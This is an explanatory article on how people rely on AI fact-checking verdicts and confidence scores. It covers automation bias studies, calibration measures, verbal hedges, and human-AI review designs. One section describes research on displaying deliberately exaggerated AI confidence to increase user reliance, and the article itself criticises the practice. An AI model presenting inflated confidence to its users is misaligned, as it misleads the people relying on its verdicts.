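People followed ChatGPT too much when it wrongly called true headlines false, and too little when it rightly called false headlines false. Someone who rejected every headline that ChatGPT called false and believed all the rest would have been right on 34 of the 40. Of the 15 headlines for which ChatGPT answered "unsure", 13 were true, but participants had no way of knowing that.

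The result for unsure answers on false headlines comes from only two headlines, so it may not generalize. It is plausible, though, because ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with a statement that the event was possible, which a reader could take as mild support. People were also 9.8 points more willing to share these two headlines. On the positive side, they were 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

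Another group saw fact-checks written by people, and its discernment was 18 points higher than that of people who saw no fact-checks. Participants weren't told who had written these fact-checks, so the result doesn't show that readers trust people more than AI. The human fact-checks were always right, began by clearly stating whether the claim was true or false, and described the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected these answers a year later than the others.

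Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer, those who opened a fact-check that rightly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't open it. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this comparison can't show cause and effect. People chose which fact-checks to open, and may have picked headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation. On average, offering the choice made almost no difference to people's discernment compared with never offering a fact-check.

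If people do use fact-checks this way, showing a verdict on request has a serious weakness, because those who most need to change their minds may open the fact-check and then disregard it.

### Does expertise protect people?

The best evidence on experts comes from medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

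| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, and only the most experienced group did that well.

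The study probably overstates how badly an AI misleads radiologists. The researchers did not test how radiologists performed without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the errors on those 12 mammograms might have happened anyway. The AI's first ten suggestions were also right, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. A common rule for estimating a success rate from a short record adds one success and one failure, which puts the AI's estimated rate at 11 out of 12, or 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the study measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a working tool.

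A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but experience seems to protect readers from following the AI's false alarms.

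Experience may help less when the AI wrongly reports that nothing is there. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed directly that they paid less attention to these cases, looking at them less often and for less time. This suggests that a false alarm might be easier for an expert to resist because it prompts them to look at something they can recognize as harmless, which a false all-clear does not.

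The same could happen in fact-checking. If the AI wrongly labels a claim false, a journalist may go to the source and discover the mistake, but if it wrongly labels a claim true, the journalist may stop checking. None of these studies tested that. Experts can also follow an AI too little. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists gave the AI's probabilities far too little weight.

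### Why experiments disagree

Researchers can count how often people accept wrong verdicts, or they can compare people with an ideal checker who has the same information. The same behavior can count as following the verdict too much by one standard and too little by the other.

For example, in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's study, people were right 79% of the time when the AI gave a claim an 81% chance of being true. They would reach that accuracy if they agreed with the AI in 90% of the cases where it was right and 68% of those where it was wrong. In that case, a researcher counting errors would report that people accepted about two-thirds of the AI's wrong verdicts, while one comparing them with an ideal checker would report that they rejected the AI's answer too often, since accepting it every time would have made them right 81% of the time.

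The word "over-reliance" has more than one meaning. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of classifying a person who starts out wrong and switches to the AI's right answer. In two of them, the switch is appropriate or correct reliance, while in the third it is "beneficial over-reliance".

Rarely overruling an AI doesn't prove that people trust it too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, only 7.7% of final answers differed from the answers of both available AIs. People working alone were right on just over a third of the questions, while teams of people and AIs were right on 81.7%. A player who always picked the best AI on the team for each question would have been right on only about three-quarters. By contrast, participants in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) were right 66% of the time when checking facts with an AI that was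 70% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

The experiments also put people in very different situations:

| Experiment | AI's accuracy | What people learned about the AI | What it showed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, first group | 73% | Its probabilities were calibrated, and they saw the right answer after each claim | A probability |
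| Nguyen and colleagues, first experiment | About 70% on average, much lower on some claims | How confident it was in its verdict | Headline labels, then a verdict |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Right on 21 of 40 headlines, unsure on 15 | ChatGPT had written the fact-checks | A written answer |
| Rastogi and colleagues | About 60% | It was 85% accurate, which was untrue | A prediction |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 70% | Its first ten suggestions were right | A suggested rating |

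People who followed the AI too little had accurate information about it, could learn from every answer, were paid for accuracy, and could search for their own evidence. In two of the experiments where people followed an AI too much, the researchers had led them to think it was more accurate than it was. Nguyen and colleagues' workers had little financial reason to check carefully, but in the Gemini study, offering double pay for high accuracy didn't remove the harm from wrong verdicts.

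The choice of claims also matters, since the Gemini study's main results cover only low-confidence sentences, while Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested claims at every level of confidence. The experiments differ in so many ways that the effect of each difference can't be separated. But the findings are compatible, because people can accept many of an AI's wrong verdicts and also reject too many of its right ones.

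### The wrong rate or the wrong claims

People can misuse an AI by following it too often or too seldom, or by following it on the wrong claims. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define a person's reliance as the share of those cases in which they choose the AI's answer. They then compare four scores:

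- **Baseline:** the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- **Ideal:** the score of a checker who makes the best possible choice between the two answers each time, using all the information available.
- **Same-rate:** the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- **Actual:** the real person's score.

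Two measures follow from these scores:

reliance loss = (ideal − same-rate) / (ideal − baseline)

discrimination loss = (same-rate − actual) / (ideal − baseline)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and an AI disagree on 100 claims. For 50 of them, the AI cites a page that addresses the claim, and the AI is right 90% of the time. For the other 50, the page doesn't address the claim, and the AI is right only 30% of the time. An ideal checker would follow the AI only when the page addresses the claim.

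| Checker | Follows AI, relevant page | Follows AI, irrelevant page | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Always follows the AI | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it too often | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 | 50% | 0% |
| Follows it on the wrong claims | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 62 | 0% | 90% |

The checker in the last row follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal checker does, so telling them to trust it either more or less would not solve their problem. They need help seeing whether the cited page is relevant. The ideal checker also accepts 5 wrong verdicts and rejects 15 right ones, so simply counting errors would suggest both over-reliance and under-reliance even in the ideal checker.

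Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The paper suggested that over-reliance might be reducing accuracy. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

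In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity. The last experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who judged before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, meaning they came closer to following the AI at the right rate. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so judging first did not help them recognize when the AI was right.

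The main calculations assumed an ideal decision-maker with hindsight, which can exaggerate how much real people missed. A more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. None of the three tasks was fact-checking, and the method depends on knowing what each person would have answered without the AI. Applying it to fact-checks in which people record a first answer would be very useful.

### An experiment that could settle the question

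An experiment could separate the four reasons for agreeing by giving people verdicts of different accuracy on the same claims. Some participants would see verdicts from an AI that is right 90% of the time, some from one that is right 60% of the time, and some from a coin flip. The researchers would tell each group the truth about its verdicts. Another group would see no verdict, to show how well people judge these claims alone.

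Half the participants in each group would search freely while software recorded what they opened. The other half would all read the same pages for the same length of time. On a random sample of claims, participants would record an answer before seeing the verdict, so researchers could calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss.

The coin-flip group gives the cleanest test of anchoring. If people call more claims false when the coin comes up "false", the verdict has moved their threshold without giving them any information. The two AI groups would show whether people respond to accuracy. If a real verdict has a smaller effect when everyone reads the same pages, reduced or one-sided reading explains part of its influence, and researchers could use the search records to tell which. They could compare the remaining effect with the log-odds rule to see whether people had moved too far or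 not far enough.

The right design depends on how fact-checkers use the verdict. Delaying it makes sense if they anchor on it, and requiring them to open the sources makes sense if they have stopped reading them. If they are mostly adjusting their judgments reasonably, hiding the verdict would only remove useful information.

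## Does a confidence score help people spot wrong verdicts?

People can follow an AI about as often as they should and still follow it when it's wrong. A confidence score looks like the simplest way to show them which verdicts to doubt. For this to work, wrong verdicts have to get lower scores than right ones. People also have to be able to find a better answer once they doubt the AI's, which they couldn't do in several experiments.

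### Calibration and discrimination

The AI described earlier is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every claim. A second AI could be equally accurate but report 95% for half the claims and 65% for the rest, and be right at those rates. In 200 claims, it would make 5 mistakes in the 95% group and 35 in the 65% group. Someone with time to recheck 100 claims could choose the 65% group and cover 35 of the 40 mistakes. With the first AI, they could only pick 100 claims at random, which would cover about 20.

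The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by score, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its verdicts that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total number of verdicts. Both AIs in the example have an ECE of 0, so ECE can't be used to distinguish them.

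They differ in discrimination, which is how well the scores distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the second AI, the right verdict has the higher score in 52% of pairs of right and wrong verdicts, and the scores tie in 43%, so the AUC is 0.73.

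| AI | Score on the easier half (95% right) | Score on the harder half (65% right) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.73 |
| Third | 99% | 98% | 0.185 | 0.73 |

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The third AI is badly overconfident, but a developer could correct that by displaying 95% whenever it gives 99%, and 65% whenever it gives 98%. Relabeling scores this way would not help the first AI, because it gives every claim the same score.

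### How a language model's confidence is obtained

One method calculates a confidence score from token probabilities. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "true" a probability of 60% and "false" 20%, with the rest spread over other words, its relative confidence in "true" is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. For open-ended questions, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and calculate the probability of "true" in the same way.

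Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one as a percentage. This works with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found this method less accurate than using token probabilities.

The third method is to run the model many times and count how often it reaches the same verdict. This takes more computation, and it can miss mistakes the model makes consistently. If every search returns the same misleading page, for example, all the runs may agree on the wrong verdict.

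None of these methods comes close to perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods and models. In the paper's example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer some questions would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

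Steyvers and colleagues found that token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers to quiz questions with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, using models released between 2022 and 2024. In the Gemini study by Jain and colleagues, nearly half of the AI's errors were in the 15% of sentences with the lowest agreement across runs.

These results come from different questions and models, so they don't establish which method is best for fact-checking.

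### Doubting the AI without knowing better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether confidence scores help people decide when to trust an AI. They asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, chosen so that the AI's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Workers made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw a message that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

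The message changed people's trust in the AI as intended. Without it, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With it, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. But their final accuracy did not clearly improve. People alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so when they doubted its answer, they had no better one. When the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

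A calibrated score for a true/false verdict shouldn't fall below 50%, so a person who knows nothing else has no reason to reverse even the AI's least confident verdict. But a low score can prompt them to look for more evidence. Zhang and colleagues' participants had only the details on the screen, whereas a fact-checker can open another source.

Steyvers and colleagues found much the same with language models. They showed 301 people a model's answers and explanations, without any score, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. The token probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

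The researchers then tried explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analyzed only the responses where the phrase matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, however, people's own answers were no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the answers they doubted. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

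Some evidence from fact-checking also suggests that people respond only slightly to scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment as Warren and colleagues, reports people's confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Average confidence differed by only about 0.14 points between right and wrong AI advice.

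### What a verbal warning does

A chatbot can express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with yes-or-no medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from a real Microsoft product and chose them so that half were wrong. For some participants, four of the eight answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

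| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI answers with no hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with a general hedge | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 72.8% |

The first-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's answers. The gain from general hedges could be due to chance.

However, the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so an "I'm not sure" was as likely to precede a right answer as a wrong one and could not have shown people which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have made people more cautious in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. More caution does almost no harm when the AI is right only half the time, but it would do more harm with a more accurate AI.

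The results for individual answers give a rough idea of how much discrimination matters. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. Suppose those effects held for 1,000 claims and an AI that is right on 80% of them. Hedging a random half of the verdicts would lose about 4 right answers overall. Hedging the lower-scoring half of the second AI's verdicts in the example above would gain about 5. Both numbers are only illustrations, because Kim and colleagues' estimates are too uncertain to support more.

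The hedges also led people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A low confidence score could help fact-checkers in the same way. However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in the future.

### When the score is too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low on average. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three choices. Each person answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied the AI's average confidence but kept its accuracy at 70%.

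| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate for its advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were 10 points too high or too low, people lost about 40% or more of the benefit. They accepted too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much right advice from the underconfident one. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores recognized them as too high, and 29% of those who saw deflated scores recognized them as too low.

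This is not surprising, because the difference is hard to see in a small number of cases. An AI that is right 70% of the time will often be right on 16 of 20 claims by luck, which is the result people would expect if a score of 80% were accurate. To tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence, a person would need to learn the right answers to about 80 claims, and ordinary readers almost never get that kind of feedback.

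In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognized the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less, but they also trusted its predictions less overall and rejected more of its right advice. Their results did not clearly improve.

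### The argument for exaggerating

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that an accurate confidence score isn't always the most useful one. If people give an AI's advice too little weight, a designer can compensate by showing a score higher than the AI's actual confidence.

They tested this in four steps:

1. They collected thousands of judgments on dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. People answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could revise.
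2. They trained a small model to predict whether a person would change their answer, and by how much. People had moved their answer only about half the time.
3. They used this model to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers.
4. They showed new participants either the original or the adjusted confidence.

The adjustment changes the logit (log-odds) of the AI's confidence in its preferred answer from A to αA + β, and people see the resulting confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and one of 90% becomes 96%. The AI's preferred answer and the order of its scores stay the same, so its AUC doesn't change, but its ECE gets worse.

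People who saw the adjusted confidence were more accurate in nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, the exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. It helped most where the advice was best. (The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which made it right on 78% to 90% of questions, while individuals alone were right on 64% to 73%.)

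This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose participants did worse with an overconfident AI. One likely reason is that the AI in that study was right only 70% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues saw their largest gains with advice that was right about 90% of the time, so most of the extra agreement was with right answers. People may also have given too little weight to advice with unexaggerated confidence in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, and about the right weight in Li and colleagues'.

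Exaggerating the AI's confidence helps most in cases where a person adds least. In the first round, people who saw the original advice on paintings were right 75.5% of the time, while the advice was right 90% of the time. A gain of 8.5 points would still leave them less accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion. When the AI is unsure about a claim and a person could correct it, exaggeration makes a doubtful verdict look reliable, so a fact-checker who sees 80% confidence instead of 60% has less reason to open another source.

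The benefit may not last, either. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got no feedback on individual answers, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that the gain from exaggeration in fact-checking would disappear once people learned what the numbers meant. Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people who discover the exaggeration may also reject good advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. A point or two of accuracy would be a poor reason for a news organization to publish a false probability when it asks readers to trust its methods.

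*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that understating confidence can also have a benefit. In its experiment on learning, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Others saw corrected probabilities or just its answers.

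Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell by about a third, and they gave fewer extreme answers. Their accuracy rose by about 4 points, but it rose by about 3 in the other groups, so they hadn't clearly become better at recognizing the cells.

This could matter for fact-checkers, since Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's participants fell short mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. A trainer could show understated scores during practice, tell people that the scores are understated, and switch to accurate ones for real claims. If the scores for real claims were understated too, people might reject the AI's advice, as they did in Li and colleagues' study.

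### When the AI's confidence conflicts with the person's

Even perfectly calibrated scores can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision, according to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They assume that a person becomes more inclined to mark a claim true, or at least no less inclined, as the AI's confidence that it is true rises or as their own does. The right answers don't always follow this pattern, even though it seems obviously reasonable.

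The table gives an invented example. Each of its four cells covers the same number of claims and shows the share that are actually true.

| AI's probability that the claim is true | Person leans "false" | Person leans "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 40% | 5% | 75% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because each row averages out to its score. The person's hunches are slightly informative too. But claims that both think are probably true are usually false, perhaps because many are popular myths that the person has heard and the AI has learned from its training data. When only one of them leans toward "true", it is often because that one has seen good evidence.

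The best strategy is to mark a claim true when exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, leans toward "true", which gives 82.5% accuracy. A sensible person would not discover this without a lot of feedback, because it means trusting a claim less when the AI agrees with them that it is true. If people respond to confidence in the normal way, the best they can do is mark a claim true when at least one of the two leans toward "true", which gives 72.5%.

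Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence "aligned" if this never happens. Formally, if h is the person's confidence that the claim is true and b is the AI's, then

P(true | h, b) ≤ P(true | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

They prove that with perfect alignment, at least one of the best possible strategies responds to confidence in the normal way. If violations of alignment are no larger than α, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best strategy of this kind scores at most 2.5α below the best possible strategy.

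One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the screen would show 30% instead of 60% to someone who already leans toward "true", and 90% to someone who leans toward "false". The person could then follow the number. This requires a judge-first design, because the person has to give their own view before the software can set the score. It also requires records of people's first answers and the right answers, which a company with paid raters could collect but the operator of a public chatbot usually couldn't.

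There is better evidence that alignment matters than that designers can improve it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalyzed 15,063 judgments from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks. People with AI help did better than the AI alone only at recognizing cities, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differ in many ways, so we can't conclude that alignment was the reason.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), they then ran a controlled test, a card game with 703 participants. People saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. An AI then gave them a perfectly calibrated probability. The researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards people saw. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage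 points more often.

Adjusting the AI's probabilities to account for people's confidence helped much less. It cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but increased the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when people's first guess had been good but weak when it had been poor. A finer adjustment might do better, but fact-checkers' confidence is much harder to model than guesses about a pile of cards.

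### Percentages, words, colors and warnings

A percentage is the most precise format, but the extra precision may not help much, since people in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment did just as well with three levels. A percentage can also be ambiguous. If a screen shows "false" and "10%", a reader can't tell whether the claim has a 10% chance of being true or the verdict has a 10% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues' "N times out of 10" format avoids this because it includes what the number counts.

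Words feel more natural in a chatbot's answer, but small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is surprisingly large, but some of it may be chance, since the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase. Still, a designer who uses words should choose a few fixed phrases and test how readers interpret them, instead of leaving the wording to the model.

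Colors can show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) asked 104 employees of a large technology company to compare several designs. Every design showed the same answer about Beyoncé's film roles next to a correct passage from Wikipedia. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. One design colored every part of the answer from red to green, another highlighted only the parts with factuality scores below 0.5, and a third added numbers.

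Participants liked full coloring of whole phrases best, and found the answer easy to check that way. They also trusted the AI more than when the same answer had no markings. This extra trust isn't clearly an improvement, because the answer was half wrong, though people may reasonably prefer a system that marks its own mistakes. The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether the colors helped anyone find an error.

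Highlighting can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that supported the models' answers. The highlights marked relevance, not confidence. They helped people with limited time recognize right answers, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. Green text could similarly make a confident mistake more convincing.

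A warning that appears only at low confidence keeps the screen simple and helps people decide where to focus, but they may take the absence of a warning as approval. Kim and colleagues' results offer some reassurance. When the AI was wrong and gave no hedge, people who saw general hedges on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any. But those hedges were random, so people had little reason to treat a missing one as a good sign. They would have much more reason to do so if the warnings were reliable, and errors without a warning could become harder to catch. In the Gemini study, a warning on sentences with confidence of 62% or lower would have missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

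## What the human check adds when the AI already has a verdict

An organization that uses confidence scores to decide which claims to send to people still has to decide what it wants from the people checking them, because a screen layout that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another. A news site wants an accurate final answer. A company testing its AI wants labels that don't depend on the AI's verdicts, because otherwise it is partly comparing the AI with itself. A company training a new model can tolerate many scattered mistakes in the labels, but not the same mistake over and over.

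### Counting disagreements

A human check can correct the AI only where the two disagree. In the 100-claim example, the AI is right on 80 claims. Suppose a third group of people gets no AI help and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. They catch 14 of the AI's 20 errors, but they also raise 24 false alarms by disagreeing with it on 24 of the 80 claims it got right.

| What people see | Disagreements | AI errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy of people's answers |
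|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 38 | 14 | 24 | 70% |
| Evidence only | 24 | 12 | 12 | 80% |
| Verdict | 9 | 5 | 4 | 81% |

If the person's answer is final, every false alarm becomes a mistake, and the unaided group does worst by far. If a second reviewer instead settles every disagreement correctly, accuracy rises to 94% for the unaided group, 92% for the evidence group and 85% for the verdict group.

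Those last two points take more reviews per error caught. Replacing the verdict with evidence adds 15 reviews and catches seven more errors, or about two reviews per error. Removing the evidence as well adds another 14 reviews but catches only two more errors, or seven reviews per error. If the second reviewer is right on just 70% of disagreements, the evidence group ends up at about 85% accuracy, ahead of the other two groups at 82% to 83%.

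### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The unaided group catches 14 of the AI's errors only if its own errors are independent of the AI's. In practice, a misleading headline may fool both. Suppose the group is still right on 70 claims, but these are 60 of the 80 the AI got right and 10 of the 20 it got wrong. The group is as accurate as before but catches 10 of the AI's errors instead of 14.

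*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging the 40 political headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The paper also simulated a procedure that sends disagreements between a person and an AI to a second person who has seen neither answer. This procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

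The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If human and AI errors had been independent, the two rates should have been about equal. People who received the AI's advice directly had the opposite problem, keeping their own answer in 80% of the disputes where the AI was wrong but switching to the AI's in only 34% of those where it was right.

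The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disputes, so accepting its answer every time would settle about 21 correctly. At these rates, tiebreakers would also settle about 21 correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people who received advice. On average, then, using a tiebreaker avoided the errors people made by ignoring good advice but didn't add much to the AI's accuracy. The procedure was more accurate than the AI in some of the tasks.

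It needed a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the result was 17 points more accurate than with AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the top third, but about a point less accurate if the tiebreaker came from the bottom third.

### Experts who review the AI's reasons

A reviewer can do better than a blind tiebreaker when there is evidence to compare. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims.

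An AI then checked the same claims. Where it disagreed with the recorded label, a specialist compared the AI's reasons with the existing ones and decided whether to change the label. Each round used a stronger AI system, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three.

In the first round, the AI was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the specialists ended up more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. They switched 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer 83% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Few experiments on AI advice have found people this good at telling when to change their minds.

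There are two reasons for caution. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so someone who marked them all "unsupported" would have been right 84% of the time. The study also had no group of specialists who took a second look without the AI, and a second look alone might also have helped. The three rounds of review were fairly quick, though, taking about a third of the experts' total time, because each round left fewer disagreements to settle.

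### How often combining people and AI helps

Results like this are unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
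|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination did better than either alone at creating content, though that gain could be due to chance. In one experiment, people were right on 81% of bird photos and the AI on 73%, and together they were right on 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging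 when to trust the AI.

Fact-checking is a decision between fixed options, and the AI is now often better at it than the person, so it falls into both categories where the analysis found losses. Showing a confidence score or an explanation did not significantly change the results. The display may still matter, because an average over many tasks can hide effects in opposite directions. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis contains little evidence about other ways to divide the work.

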